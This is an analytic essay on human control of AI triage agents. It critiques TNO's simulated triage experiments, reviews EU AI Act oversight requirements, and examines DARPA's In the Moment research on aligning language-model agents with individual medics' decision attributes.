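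By this standard, TNO's agent is close to the torpedo. Its formula leaves no room for interpretation, so the same patient with the same beds available will always get the same care. But the officer made only some of the decisions that the agent carries out, since the designers chose the thresholds, the weight of each preference and, in 2020, the rule for breaking ties.

The chapter allows several people to share prior control, so the designers' part in it isn't a problem in itself. But it is hard to find one person who meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone who both understands the system and is responsible for it. An officer who has seen only the four questions can't predict that a fifth of a point may leave a patient without a bed, and the designers, who could predict this, aren't in charge of the emergency unit.

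Prior control also depends on what the human can foresee. In one of the chapter's examples, a human decides before a surveillance flight that the drone must not fly low over civilians. This works because the human can foresee that civilians may be there, and one rule covers the situation. A triage officer has to instruct the agent without knowing how many patients will come, in what order, or how ill they will be.

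The main objection to this arrangement, raised by Van den Bosch and colleagues, is that a task may be too complex for anyone to turn human decision making into numbers that a machine can use. They feared the agent might then have to improvise. TNO's agent never did, because its formula always produced an answer. For the same reason, nothing alerted the officer when a case went beyond what the instructions were meant to cover.

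Instructions also stay the same when a person's aims change. An officer who realised halfway through the round that they should start holding beds back had no way to tell the agent.

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that prior control "contributes little" to meaningful human control. Their evidence is that the professionals tended to distance themselves from the agent's decisions, and that teams in the 2021 experiment complied with the guidelines more often when the officer took advice from the agent or shared the patients with it. This is reasonable evidence against the way TNO instructed its agents, but weaker evidence against prior control in general, because participants had only four questions, could not set the weights and could not correct their answers after seeing the agent at work.

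### Ways to strengthen the officer's control

One remedy in the original design was for the officer to revise the answers after each round. Van der Waa and colleagues foresaw that officers might still not feel in control, because the effects of a revision may be hard to see. The next round has different patients, so if an officer stops favouring younger people and then sees more older people in intensive care, either the new answer or the new patients could be the reason.

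After the interviews, van der Waa and colleagues proposed showing officers the consequences of their instructions in advance, for instance by simulating the agent's behaviour. They did not test the idea, but TNO's software could easily run the agent twice on the same sixteen patients, once with the old answers and once with the new ones, and list everyone whose care changed. An officer about to favour women, married people, older people and health workers would then see the librarian lose his ward bed, though the preview would miss any problem that did not occur among those sixteen patients.

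The professionals wanted the power to overrule the agent, and the fixed wait before each decision could give them time to do so. The agent would show where it was going to send the patient, and the officer could stop it before the wait ended. If the officer did nothing, the patient would still get care on time. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* includes a similar pattern, combining advance instructions with human control up to the last moment. In general, it recommends making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while leaving room for late changes.

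An officer who tried to check all sixteen decisions would probably feel the same pressure as before. Many officers might let bad decisions through, as participants often did in Verhagen and colleagues' firefighting experiment. Officers also can't overrule the agent when the connection fails, which is one of the situations where a pre-instructed agent is supposed to be most useful.

Another option is to limit when the agent may act alone. Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile system, can fire autonomously, but its users allow this only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. A hospital could likewise let an agent decide alone only once the queue reaches a certain length, or only until one intensive-care bed remains.

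### What EU law would require of a hospital version

TNO's simulation was not a regulated deployment of AI. The patients were fictitious, and both studies took place before the EU adopted its AI Act. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose determines whether it counts as high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. TNO built its agents to study human control. A hospital that used them to allocate care to real patients would be in a different legal position.

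Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, open for consultation until 23 July 2026, show how regulators may apply the list. What TNO's agents did is close to one of the draft's examples, discussed in Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026): a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing a clinical assessment.

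Under the draft, which is not binding, having a clinician review the output does not exempt a system from being classified as high-risk, so hospital versions of the advice and divided arrangements would probably count as high-risk too. Osborne Clarke adds that a triage tool that also qualifies as a medical device would have to comply with both sets of rules. Regulators may also treat connected modules as one system, in which case the questionnaire could fall under the same duties as the agent that uses the answers.

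The arrangements differ more in how easily they could satisfy Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The table compares the main abilities Article 14 requires with what the seven professionals could do in the pre-instructed round.

| What the overseer should be able to do | The professionals in the pre-instructed round |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor its operation | They could watch, but the speed overwhelmed all seven |
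| Stay alert to automation bias | They had instructions to be critical, but four lacked the motivation to supervise |
| Interpret the output correctly | They could ask for explanations, which two seldom read |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | They could not |
| Intervene or stop the system | They could not |

Article 14 requires these abilities as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. A manufacturer might argue that nobody can be expected to stop a rescue robot that has lost its connection, but it would be much harder to defend leaving out a stop button in a hospital where the officer sits in front of the screen. Careful instructions could make oversight easier but couldn't replace it, because the article covers the period when the system is in use. Even an override button might not be enough if patients arrived too fast for the officer to use it sensibly.

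These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date. Osborne Clarke gives August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because they come under product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices.

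## An experiment comparing the four arrangements

The seven health professionals described working with each agent, but their interviews couldn't show which arrangement kept the most patients alive or followed the guidelines most closely. Van den Bosch and colleagues measured both in February 2021, when 21 people without medical training triaged patients in all four arrangements. They mainly wanted to find out whether meaningful human control can be measured in practice. Comparing the arrangements was a secondary aim, and some design features that matter little for the main aim weaken the comparison.

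### Four rounds for each participant

The participants were 19 to 47 years old, with an average age of 27. All had a higher education and an affinity with technology. To keep the group uniform, the researchers excluded anyone who studied or worked in medicine. Three people took part in each session, each at a laptop in a quiet room, and earned 15 euros an hour.

Everyone triaged alone first and then answered the questions about their values. They then completed the three rounds with an agent in random order, watching a short introductory video before each. They filled out the same questionnaire after every round.

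Each of the 21 participants worked in all four arrangements, so the researchers could compare each person's results across them. Someone who is good at triage does better in every round, which doesn't favour any one arrangement. This makes it possible to detect large differences with so few people.

The researchers composed four similar series of sixteen patients and assigned one series to each arrangement. The patients therefore differed between rounds, but all participants saw the same patients under a given arrangement.

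### Three measures of control

Van den Bosch and colleagues split meaningful human control into three parts, based on what a person leading a team with an agent is trying to achieve.

- **Subjective control** is the control that the person experiences. Participants rated four statements on a five-point scale, about keeping an overview of patients and beds, feeling time pressure, making appropriate decisions and distributing care well. The software also showed them four randomly chosen patients again and asked how content they were with those decisions.
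- **Normative control** is the ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority. An ambulance nurse with over twenty years' experience studied all 64 patient cards and judged, for each patient, whether intensive care, the ward and home would each comply with the guidelines. The score is the share of the sixteen decisions that the nurse considered compliant.
- **Moral control** is the ability to make the team act on the person's own moral values. Each decision scored +1 if it fitted the values the participant had stated, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated, and the researchers averaged the sixteen scores.

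Van der Waa and colleagues had proposed three similar measures after the 2020 study. For the third, they suggested asking people whether they found their team's behaviour ethically appropriate. The 2021 experiment used the earlier questionnaire answers instead.

The researchers also measured moral load, the effort of considering and applying moral principles, using four statements. These covered feeling responsible for the patients, facing inconclusive guidelines, making choices one would be reluctant to make in real life, and feeling uncomfortable about some of those choices. Participants also rated how likeable, difficult and believable the task was. The number of survivors came from the health model.

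### Guideline compliance and survival

Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines, or about 35 of each participant's 64. The researchers attribute the low rate to a shortage of beds, which they created on purpose. When four patients need intensive care and there are only three beds, one decision cannot comply, whatever the officer does.

The arrangement significantly affected compliance (F(3, 60) = 18.79) and the number of survivors (F(3, 18) = 33.7). The table compares the arrangements in pairs. A t-value is the average difference between two rounds divided by the uncertainty in that average. With 21 participants, a t-value above about 2.09 is significant at the usual 5% level. For a Z-value, the limit is 1.96, ignoring its sign. Asterisks mark the differences the paper reports as significant.

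| Pair | Compliance, t(20) | Survivors, t(20) | Moral load, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only and advice | 3.15* | 7.1* | −0.82 |
| Human-only and divided | 5.58* | 2.26* | −0.46 |
| Human-only and pre-instructed | 1.57 | 2.03 | −2.48* |
| Advice and divided | 3.31* | 2.81* | −0.77 |
| Advice and pre-instructed | 2.76* | 8.60* | −2.86* |
| Divided and pre-instructed | 8.37* | 4.94* | −2.91* |

Compliance was highest in the divided round, followed by the advice round. It was lowest when participants worked alone, but compliance in the pre-instructed round was not significantly higher.

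More patients survived in the advice and divided rounds than in the other two. The paper does not state whether advice or division saved more, but the t-values fit only if advice did. If division had saved more, its lead over the human-only round would be the sum of its lead over advice and advice's lead over the human-only round. Those two differences have t-values of 2.81 and 7.1, so their sum could not have a t-value as low as the 2.26 reported.

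The two best arrangements ranked in opposite order on the two measures. Participants followed the guidelines most closely when they divided the patients with the agent, but saved the most patients when they took its advice. One possible reason is that the advising agent also showed statistics about earlier patients, which could have helped participants see who would gain most from a bed, even when the guidelines prioritized someone else. Another possible reason is that the patients in the advice series were easier to save.

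The t-values show how consistent a difference was but not how many lives it amounted to, and the paper's text and tables don't give the average number of survivors, so a gain could be one patient or several. If the differences were normally distributed across participants, about 20 of the 21 would have saved more patients with advice than alone, and 14 or 15 would have with division.

The researchers made six comparisons for each outcome and report no correction, although each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. Most of the marked differences remain significant under Holm's method, a common correction. Survival was higher with division than in the human-only round, but that difference does not remain significant, so the evidence that advice saves patients is much stronger than the evidence that division does.

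Health among the survivors was high in every arrangement. The pre-instructed round differed from the human-only round (t = 2.82) and the divided round (t = 2.14), but neither difference is significant after the same correction. Average health among survivors is also a poor measure of the quality of care. If three patients survive with a health of 90 out of 100, the average is 90. Saving a fourth patient, who survives with a health of 50, lowers the average to 80.

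### What participants felt

Moral load was lowest in the pre-instructed round. After Holm's correction, the difference from the human-only round narrowly missed significance, but the differences from the other two rounds remained significant.

The wording of the statements makes a lower score likely whenever the agent decides. Three of the four are about choices the participant had to make, such as feeling uncomfortable about "some of my choices", and participants made no choices in the pre-instructed round. The low score may mean that the agent relieved participants of a burden, that they stopped caring about the outcome, or only that the statements no longer applied.

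Participants also liked the pre-instructed round least and found it less believable than the other two agent rounds. Several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved. The paper gives p < .001 for the overall tests of likeability and believability, but the reported statistics (χ² = 10.3 and 9.46, with two degrees of freedom) correspond to about .006 and .009, which are still significant. The arrangement did not significantly affect how difficult participants found the task.

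The abstract describes the results more favourably than the tests justify. It reports that participants who took advice or divided the patients "felt more engaged, were able to exercise more control, and were more compliant". The compliance claim holds for the comparison with the pre-instructed round. Participants were not asked about engagement, so that claim is based on how likeable they found the task and on their remarks to the experiment leader.

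The claim about control does not match the control questionnaire. Self-rated control did not differ significantly between the four arrangements (χ²(3) = 6.17, p about .10), and neither did participants' contentment with the decisions (χ²(3) = 3.74, p about .29). The paper nevertheless concludes that people are more likely to be discontent with a pre-instructed agent's decisions. It also says the subjective measures are sensitive to team design, but the differences it lists are in moral load, likeability and believability, which the methods section treats separately from subjective control.

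In the 2020 study, Van der Waa and colleagues gave the professionals eight statements, all under the heading of control. The 2021 experiment used nearly the same eight but assigned four to moral load and four to subjective control. Only the moral-load set showed a significant difference.

Participants may have felt more in control under some arrangements than others, even though the difference was not significant (p = .10). The test used answers from only 19 people, which may have been too few to detect a real difference.

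The questions may also have hidden a difference in control between the arrangements. A participant who only watches an agent has no decisions to make, so they report little time pressure, which raises their score for control. Van den Bosch and colleagues recognise a related problem with the statement that "my decisions" had distributed care well. A participant could agree because the agent had distributed care well, or could ignore the agent's decisions when answering. None of the four statements covers whether the participant could have changed what the agent did.

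Participants rated the task as difficult, so the researchers were surprised that they also reported a fairly good overview and not too much time pressure. Many told the experiment leader that the task was hard, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing. Participants' average contentment was 3.1. If that question used a five-point scale like the others, this score is barely above the middle and only weakly supports the paper's interpretation that participants felt in control.

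### Full control and the lowest compliance

Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the better compliance under the advice and division arrangements to the human having the final word, either directly or through the division of patients. They think compliance was lower with the pre-instructed agent because the human has no influence during the round.

The human-only round is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Participants had the most control in that round, since they made all sixteen decisions with no agent to interfere. If control during the work produced compliance, compliance should have been highest in this round, but it was lowest. A participant in full control can still misread the guidelines, forget one or run out of time.

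The researchers accept that compliance is weak evidence of normative control, since a team might follow the rules by coincidence. The human-only result shows that a person may also have control and not follow the rules. Compliance therefore can't be used to rank the arrangements by how much control the human had, but it is still worth measuring because a hospital wants its guidelines followed.

Participants in the advice round may have copied advice that met the nurse's standard, much as those in van der Stigchel's experiment failed to correct biased advice. The paper does not report how often the advice met that standard or how often participants departed from the advice.

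The result of the divided round is harder to explain by copying. If an officer and an agent each comply at their usual rate and divide the patients at random, their combined rate falls between the two. Yet compliance in the divided round was significantly higher than for either the participant alone or the agent alone. Perhaps each took the patients they handled best, or participants made better decisions because they had fewer patients. The designers had hoped for both effects. But the divided round also used its own series of patients, who may have been easier to place correctly.

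### Different patients in every arrangement

No analysis of the results can rule out this last possibility, because each series was used with only one arrangement. Any difference between two arrangements is therefore also a difference between two groups of patients.

A small difference between series would be enough to affect compliance. Suppose the nurse judged only intensive care acceptable for five patients in one series and for eight in another. With three intensive care beds, even a perfect officer would break the guidelines twice in the first series and five times in the second, so compliance could reach at most 88% and 69%, respectively. The researchers designed the series to be similar but do not report checking that all four were equally hard.

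Randomising the order of the agent rounds does not separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of the series, because each series was always used with the same arrangement. The researchers could have rotated the series, so that about five participants saw a given series in the advice round, another five saw it in the divided round, and so on. Verhagen and colleagues took more care in their firefighting experiment, varying the order of both the tasks and the robots and checking that neither order had significantly affected the results.

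The problem is worst for the pre-instructed arrangement. The agent's decisions depended on a fixed formula, the patients and the participant's four answers. Two participants who gave the same answers would get the same decisions if the patients arrived at the same times. The statistical tests treat the results as 21 separate observations, but the results are closer to a few variants of one agent triaging one list of patients. A different set of sixteen patients could have changed the agent's compliance considerably.

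Practice is a second explanation for the human-only result. The training session taught participants how to open cards and move patients but didn't include any triage, so their first triage decisions counted towards the human-only score. By the time they worked with an agent, they had handled at least sixteen patients under the guidelines.

Practice could account for much of the pattern in compliance. Compliance was significantly higher in the advice and divided rounds than in the human-only round, but it was not significantly higher in the pre-instructed round. Practice would help participants in the advice and divided rounds, where they still made decisions, but not in the pre-instructed round, where they made none. It doesn't explain why compliance was higher with division than with advice, since those rounds came in random order. A second human-only round at the end would have shown how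 much participants had improved without any agent.

The nurse's judgements are another source of uncertainty. The researchers consulted only one expert, for practical reasons, and acknowledge that several would have been better. The session lasted three hours including breaks, so the nurse had less than three minutes for each patient and under a minute for each of the 192 judgements. The nurse also judged the cards without knowing which beds were free. A participant who sent a severely ill patient to the ward because intensive care was full could therefore lose a point for making the only sensible decision left.

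### Whether participants planned ahead

The design also cannot confirm the suggestion by Van den Bosch and colleagues that many participants held back intensive-care beds for weaker patients still to come. This is partly because the compliance score counts a held-back bed as a mistake unless the nurse also accepted the ward for the fit patient. Participants who were planning for the next hour therefore can't be told apart from those who misread the card. The researchers suggest that experts could have judged each decision in context instead, but this would have taken much more work because the beds left and the patients waiting differed for every participant.

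The record of a round could have provided some evidence. A planned reservation should appear as a fit patient going to the ward while an intensive-care bed is free, and a weaker patient filling that bed later. This should happen more often early in a round than near the end. The paper reports no such analysis. This pattern could also arise by accident, so someone would have to ask the participant, ideally while replaying the decision. To learn what people felt, the researchers recommend replaying decisions and holding an open interview over asking people to rate a memory.

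The results only partly support the idea. Reserving beds should raise survival more than compliance, and survival was highest in the advice round, where participants made every decision and could carry out such a plan. But they could also have reserved beds when working alone, and that round had the lowest compliance and fewer survivors than the advice round, perhaps because participants had not yet learned the strategy. In the divided round, the agent had no information about the participant's plan and could assign the reserved bed to another patient.

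### Why moral control was near zero

The average moral-control scores were −0.02 in the human-only round, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 with division and −0.14 with pre-instruction. The average over all rounds did not differ significantly from zero (F(1, 20) = 0.45), and the arrangements did not differ significantly from each other (p = .09).

A score near zero is unsurprising for the rounds in which participants decided. Participants who followed the instruction to use personal values only where the guidelines gave no answer would show little of those values in most decisions. Normative and moral control can also conflict, since anyone who favours older patients has to lower one score to raise the other.

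The pre-instructed agent applied the participant's answers to every patient, so a sound measure should have given that round a positive score, even if a small one. Instead, the average score was −0.14. The standard deviation between participants was only 0.11, which puts the average almost six standard errors below zero and makes chance a very unlikely explanation. The researchers tested only the average over all four rounds, so their analysis does not include this result.

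Zero is probably the wrong baseline for these scores, which would otherwise imply that the agents worked against the people who had instructed them. A favoured patient scores +1 in intensive care, 0 on the ward and −1 at home. If all sixteen patients in a round have the favoured characteristic, and three end up in intensive care, six on the ward and seven at home, the score is (3 − 7) / 16 = −0.25, no matter which patient went where.

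If patients without the characteristic are scored in reverse, the two groups cancel out when they are the same size. When three quarters of the patients are favoured, an allocation that ignores the participant's values still averages about −0.13, close to the score in the pre-instructed round. The researchers could have found the right comparison by running the agent on the same patients with the preferences removed, and then reversed. If the score had barely changed, that would have meant either that the formula gave the answers too little weight or that the measure could not detect their effect.

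The paper also does not explain how it scored a decision that fits one of a participant's preferences but violates another, as can happen when a participant favours women and younger people and the patient is a woman of 70. The advice round's standard deviation of 0.98 is nearly impossible for averages that must lie between −1 and +1. Almost every participant would have needed a score near −1 or +1, with hardly any ward decisions, since those count as zero. Either the number is a mistake or the scale was wider than the paper describes.

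Some participants may also have had no preferences to measure. The paper doesn't report how many answered "no" to all four questions. In *How should ICU beds be allocated during a crisis?*, a Dutch survey from the pandemic, respondents thought that personal characteristics, including age, should not decide who gets an intensive-care bed, but they strongly supported giving priority to people with a chance of full recovery. More highly educated respondents in particular seemed to favour efficiency. TNO's participants, who were all highly educated, may have cared mostly about who would survive, which the moral-control score leaves out.

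People may also be reluctant to admit that they would rank patients by age or profession, so researchers can have them choose between patients instead of asking them outright. Reeskens, Roosma and Wanders (2021), in *The perceived deservingness of COVID-19 healthcare in the Netherlands*, showed 1,461 people pairs of fictitious patients who differed at random in age, weight, occupation and compliance with the pandemic rules, and asked who should receive treatment. Because the characteristics varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Street, Street and Flynn (2021), in *Who Gets the Last Bed?*, gave 306 Australians fourteen such pairs each and included the patients' prognosis and health before infection.

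Choices like these can still differ from what a person would do under time pressure, with more patients waiting. These studies also pooled hundreds of people's answers to describe a population's preferences. An agent that acts for one officer needs that officer's own weights, which fourteen choices can estimate only roughly.

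## Agents matched to a particular medic and the choice to delegate

DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to build agents that decide as a particular person would. TNO asked participants about their values, whereas DARPA's researchers infer them from the choices people make in triage scenarios. The researchers then set an agent to make similar choices and test whether medics will trust it with the decisions.

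### Decisions without an agreed answer

Developers normally test software by comparing its answers with correct ones. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), this doesn't work for difficult decisions, where experienced people disagree and no right answer exists. Matt Turek, then manager of the In the Moment programme, borrowed an idea from medical imaging, where radiologists can disagree about the edge of an organ. Researchers compare the edge software draws with the range of edges experts draw, and judge the software comparable to a human if its edges fall within that range over many trials. In the Moment compares an agent's triage decisions with those of trusted people in much the same way.

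Some disagreements between medics have a right answer, though. One medic may leave a patient until last because she wants to save as many people as possible, and another because he misjudges the patient's chances. Both decisions are within the range of what trusted people do, but an agent that copies the second medic would repeat his mistake.

DARPA planned to spend 24 months on triage in small military units and then 18 months on mass-casualty events. *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (DARPA, 2023), which named the research teams, still listed mass-casualty triage as the subject of the second phase. That phase began in April 2025 and extended the work to cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of two organisations that build the programme's agents. In cybersecurity, an agent has to weigh the confidentiality of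 data against its integrity and availability. Research on triage continued, and British medics took part in simulated mass-casualty trials in October 2025.

Kitware describes the aim of the second phase as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which nobody supervises the agent's decisions. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, argue that such agents are urgently needed where decisions must be made within seconds and human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. Turek expected the research to support both fully automated agents and agents that people can overrule. A fully automated agent would be pre-instructed, and TNO's professionals disliked pre-instructed agents because people could not intervene.

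### Measuring a medic and setting a target

The programme's main study of delegation is in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They measured four attributes of military medics. In the table, the examples for merit and affiliation are based on the programme's scenarios, and the other two examples are invented.

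| Attribute | What it measures | What a medic with a high score might do |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat the victim of a bombing before the bomber, who is bleeding more heavily |
| Affiliation focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their connection to the medic's own unit | Treat a soldier from the unit before an injured enemy |
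| Personal safety | How far the medic puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous | Stay behind cover until the shooting stops, although a casualty is lying in the open |
| Search or stay | How far the medic prefers looking for more patients to treating the current ones | Leave a patient whose bleeding has slowed and check the next building |

The method has five steps.

1. The medic chooses what to do in a series of scenarios, each designed to bring out a particular attribute.
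2. The researchers turn the choices into a profile of the medic.
3. They select a target for the agent, which may be close to the medic's profile or far from it.
4. The agent makes its own choices in triage scenarios, aiming for the target.
5. An alignment score measures how closely the agent's choices match the medic's.

The medic then sees the agent's decisions and rates how much they trust it.

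The second step needs a lot of data. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 choices per person in each scenario. The researchers' studies used far fewer, about twelve per attribute in one and six per scenario in the next. To compensate, they smoothed each person's choices into a probability distribution, a curve showing how often the person tends to choose each kind of option.

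A distribution also preserves differences that an average hides. A medic who always takes the middle course and one who swings between extremes can have the same average. Cohn and colleagues compared distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and increases as they differ. In an earlier internal test, they gave agents a single number as a target. Even agents designed to be ideal matches for that target typically scored only 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1.

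### Steering a language model

The fourth step depends on whether a language model will follow a target. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested this with 62 written scenarios covering six attributes:

- **Protocol focus:** following the rules even when an exception seems sensible.
- **Fairness:** treating people alike regardless of their group, identity or past actions.
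- **Risk aversion:** preferring a predictable result, even if it is somewhat worse on average.
- **Continuing care:** staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones.
- **Moral desert:** favouring patients with more moral merit, such as someone injured while helping others.
- **Utilitarianism:** trying to produce the best result for the group as a whole.

Moral desert closely resembles the later merit focus, and continuing care roughly matches "stay" in search or stay. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each option as high or low on an attribute. At least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

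Hu and colleagues first gave the model a description of how someone high or low on the attribute behaves. They then added a form of voting, in which the model answered five times under the target description and five times under the opposite one. An option gained a vote each time the model chose it under the target description and lost one each time the model chose it under the opposite.

Suppose the target is high fairness. The model picks patient A four times and patient B once under the high-fairness description, and does the reverse under the low-fairness description. Patient A gets 4 − 1 = 3 votes and patient B gets 1 − 4 = −3, so the agent treats A.

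The table shows the average percentage of choices that matched the target. The first figure in each cell is for high targets and the second for low ones.

| Model | No description | Description | Description and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

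Llama 2 and Mistral followed the targets fairly well once voting was added, but Falcon hardly responded to them. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages matter less than the method. One weakness of the method was that the software explained each decision by showing the reasoning from one randomly chosen answer that supported the winning option, so a medic would read a single argument for a decision based on ten answers.

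High and low targets are too crude to represent a particular medic. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, used a scale from 0 to 100. Given a definition of the attribute and a few scored examples, the language model rates how strongly each option expresses the attribute. The agent then uses simple arithmetic to select the option closest to the target, rather than asking the model to choose. Across the attributes tested, this method raised the average alignment score by 31% over a baseline language model with no target.

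In one scenario, an army medic has two patients: a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe thigh wound. Treating the soldier scores 100 for favouring one's own group, and treating the enemy scores 10. The table applies the rule to four possible targets.

| Target | Distance from treating the soldier | Distance from treating the enemy | Agent treats |
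|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 80 | Soldier |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | Soldier |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | Enemy |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | Enemy |

The agent favours the soldier when its target is above 55, halfway between the two options' scores. A medic who favoured the soldier in five of nine such choices would average 60. An agent with a target of 60 would favour the soldier in all nine and average 100. The alignment score is 1 minus the gap between the agent's average and its target, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this agent would score 0.6. It can do better if the scenarios offer options with a wider range of scores, but in similar cases it acts on a medic's mild preference every time.

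*Steerable Pluralism* (2025), also from Kitware's team, extends the method to several attributes. The model rates each option once on every attribute, and the software can reuse those ratings for any target. A unit could therefore switch the agent from one medic's profile to another's without rerunning the model on the same case. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tested a different decision method on Hu and colleagues' six attributes, again with high and low targets.

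Newer models can follow more precise instructions, though not all do. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) told models how to weigh safety against the use of resources and inferred the weight they applied from their decisions. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instruction closely over most of the range of weights when they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off barely changed their decisions even when the instruction changed a lot.

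When no priority was stated, the models' emphasis on safety varied from moderate to strong, and clinicians could not easily predict their priorities. In the Moment's baseline agent therefore also makes value judgements, although nobody chose them. How strongly medics prefer an aligned agent to the baseline may depend on which model serves as the baseline.

### The study of military medics

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and they report results for 64. Most of the recruits were combat medics, and the rest included nurses, paramedics and physician assistants. The slides are undated, and no peer-reviewed report of the study seems to have appeared.

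The aligned agents matched their targets significantly better than the baseline agents did, both on each of the four attributes and when the target combined all four attributes of an actual participant. McVay and colleagues report that the advantage held for different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

In the study of trust, participants saw decisions by aligned, baseline and misaligned agents. They trusted an agent more if its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the agents were matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they were matched on several. Both results were statistically significant, but the square of each correlation is about 0.05, so similarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest came from other things, such as differences in how trusting people are or aspects of the decisions that the attributes don't capture.

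The correlation is weaker than it looks, because the researchers deliberately used the targets most and least similar to each participant, and large contrasts normally make a relationship easier to see. The agents a medic might realistically choose between would probably differ less in alignment, and the correlation would probably be weaker.

Earlier studies in the programme had mixed results. Cohn and colleagues tested two attributes, value of life (how far a medic tries to save the largest number of people) and quality of life (how far a medic favours patients who will function well afterwards). In a trial run with 32 medics, physicians, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers then added injury-severity scores to the scenarios and showed participants the options the agent had rejected. After these changes, alignment predicted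 trust and delegation for value of life, but not for quality of life.

They then recalculated everyone's profile using patterns from a separate group of people, and alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but they applied it to the same data after the first analysis had given a disappointing result, so only a new sample could confirm the finding. McVay and colleagues' study supports the general idea with other attributes.

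Smith and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship in 263 civilians recruited online, none with medical training. Each participant made triage choices and then saw a synthetic decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. When the decision-maker made the same choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The correlations were 0.22 in one group and 0.15 in the other.

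Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when the participant agreed with the agent, but their regression doesn't support this. None of the effects of explanation was significant, and removing the explanation appeared to reduce trust more when the agent disagreed with the participant. If that pattern is real, explanations matter more when the agent does something unexpected.

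### Choosing between agents

The delegation results in McVay and colleagues' study look much stronger than the trust results. Participants chose the aligned agent over the baseline agent in 85% of forced choices. Each one-unit increase in the alignment score multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned agent by 2.75 (the odds ratio). For a medic who was equally likely to choose either agent, that increase would raise the chance of choosing the aligned one from 50% to 73%.

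The slides do not define the unit. If the score runs from 0 to 1, one unit is the full range from no match to a perfect match. An improvement of 0.3 would then raise the chance from 50% to only about 58%.

A weak correlation with trust and an 85% preference can occur together. A medic who trusts one agent slightly more than another, and has to choose between them, will probably choose the more trusted one every time, so the choice shows which agent the medic prefers but not by how much.

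It also doesn't measure whether the medic wanted to delegate at all. The slides describe no option to keep the decision, and a forced choice normally excludes one. DARPA had planned to ask the question in the same form, with triage professionals saying which decision-maker they would delegate to. A medic who would never let software choose between two patients still had to name an agent, and choosing the aligned one counted towards the 85%.

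Kitware's descriptions of the second-phase goal blur this distinction. One gives the goal as raising the preference for aligned over baseline agents from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes the same figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. The forced choices in McVay and colleagues' study measure only preference between agents, so they can't show that medics would delegate 85% of their decisions, or even any of them.

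DARPA also planned a comparison with a human triage professional, but the slides don't include it. Medics may prefer an agent that resembles them to one that doesn't, but still prefer an experienced colleague to either.

Cohn and colleagues also did not tell participants whether a human or an AI had made the decisions. This was sensible because it kept people's attitudes to machines out of the results, but a medic in the field would know whether they were delegating to an AI. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and other research in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI.

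The British trials may help answer whether people would keep a decision rather than delegate it. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* reports that the UK's defence laboratory used the programme's methods at two military sites in October 2025. Participants reviewed decisions by a supposed medic, which was actually an AI either aligned or misaligned with them. They then decided whether they trusted this medic enough to delegate to it, and apparently they could refuse. They were told only afterwards that it was an AI. The announcement, published in March 2026, gives no results.

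### From the screen to virtual reality

People may choose differently in a written scenario than at the scene of an attack. McVay and colleagues therefore checked whether medics' attribute scores predicted their behaviour in virtual reality, where they could move around and treat casualties more freely. The slides list effects on the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and triage tags, as well as effects involving proximity and sudden threats.

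This is a useful check, and TNO had nothing comparable for its questionnaire. But the slides give no figures for any of the effects, so a medic with a high affiliation score might have treated members of the unit first in nearly every case, or only slightly more often than other medics did. The test also covers only how well the scores describe the medics, not whether an agent with the same scores would make good decisions in the same setting.

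### Trust and survival

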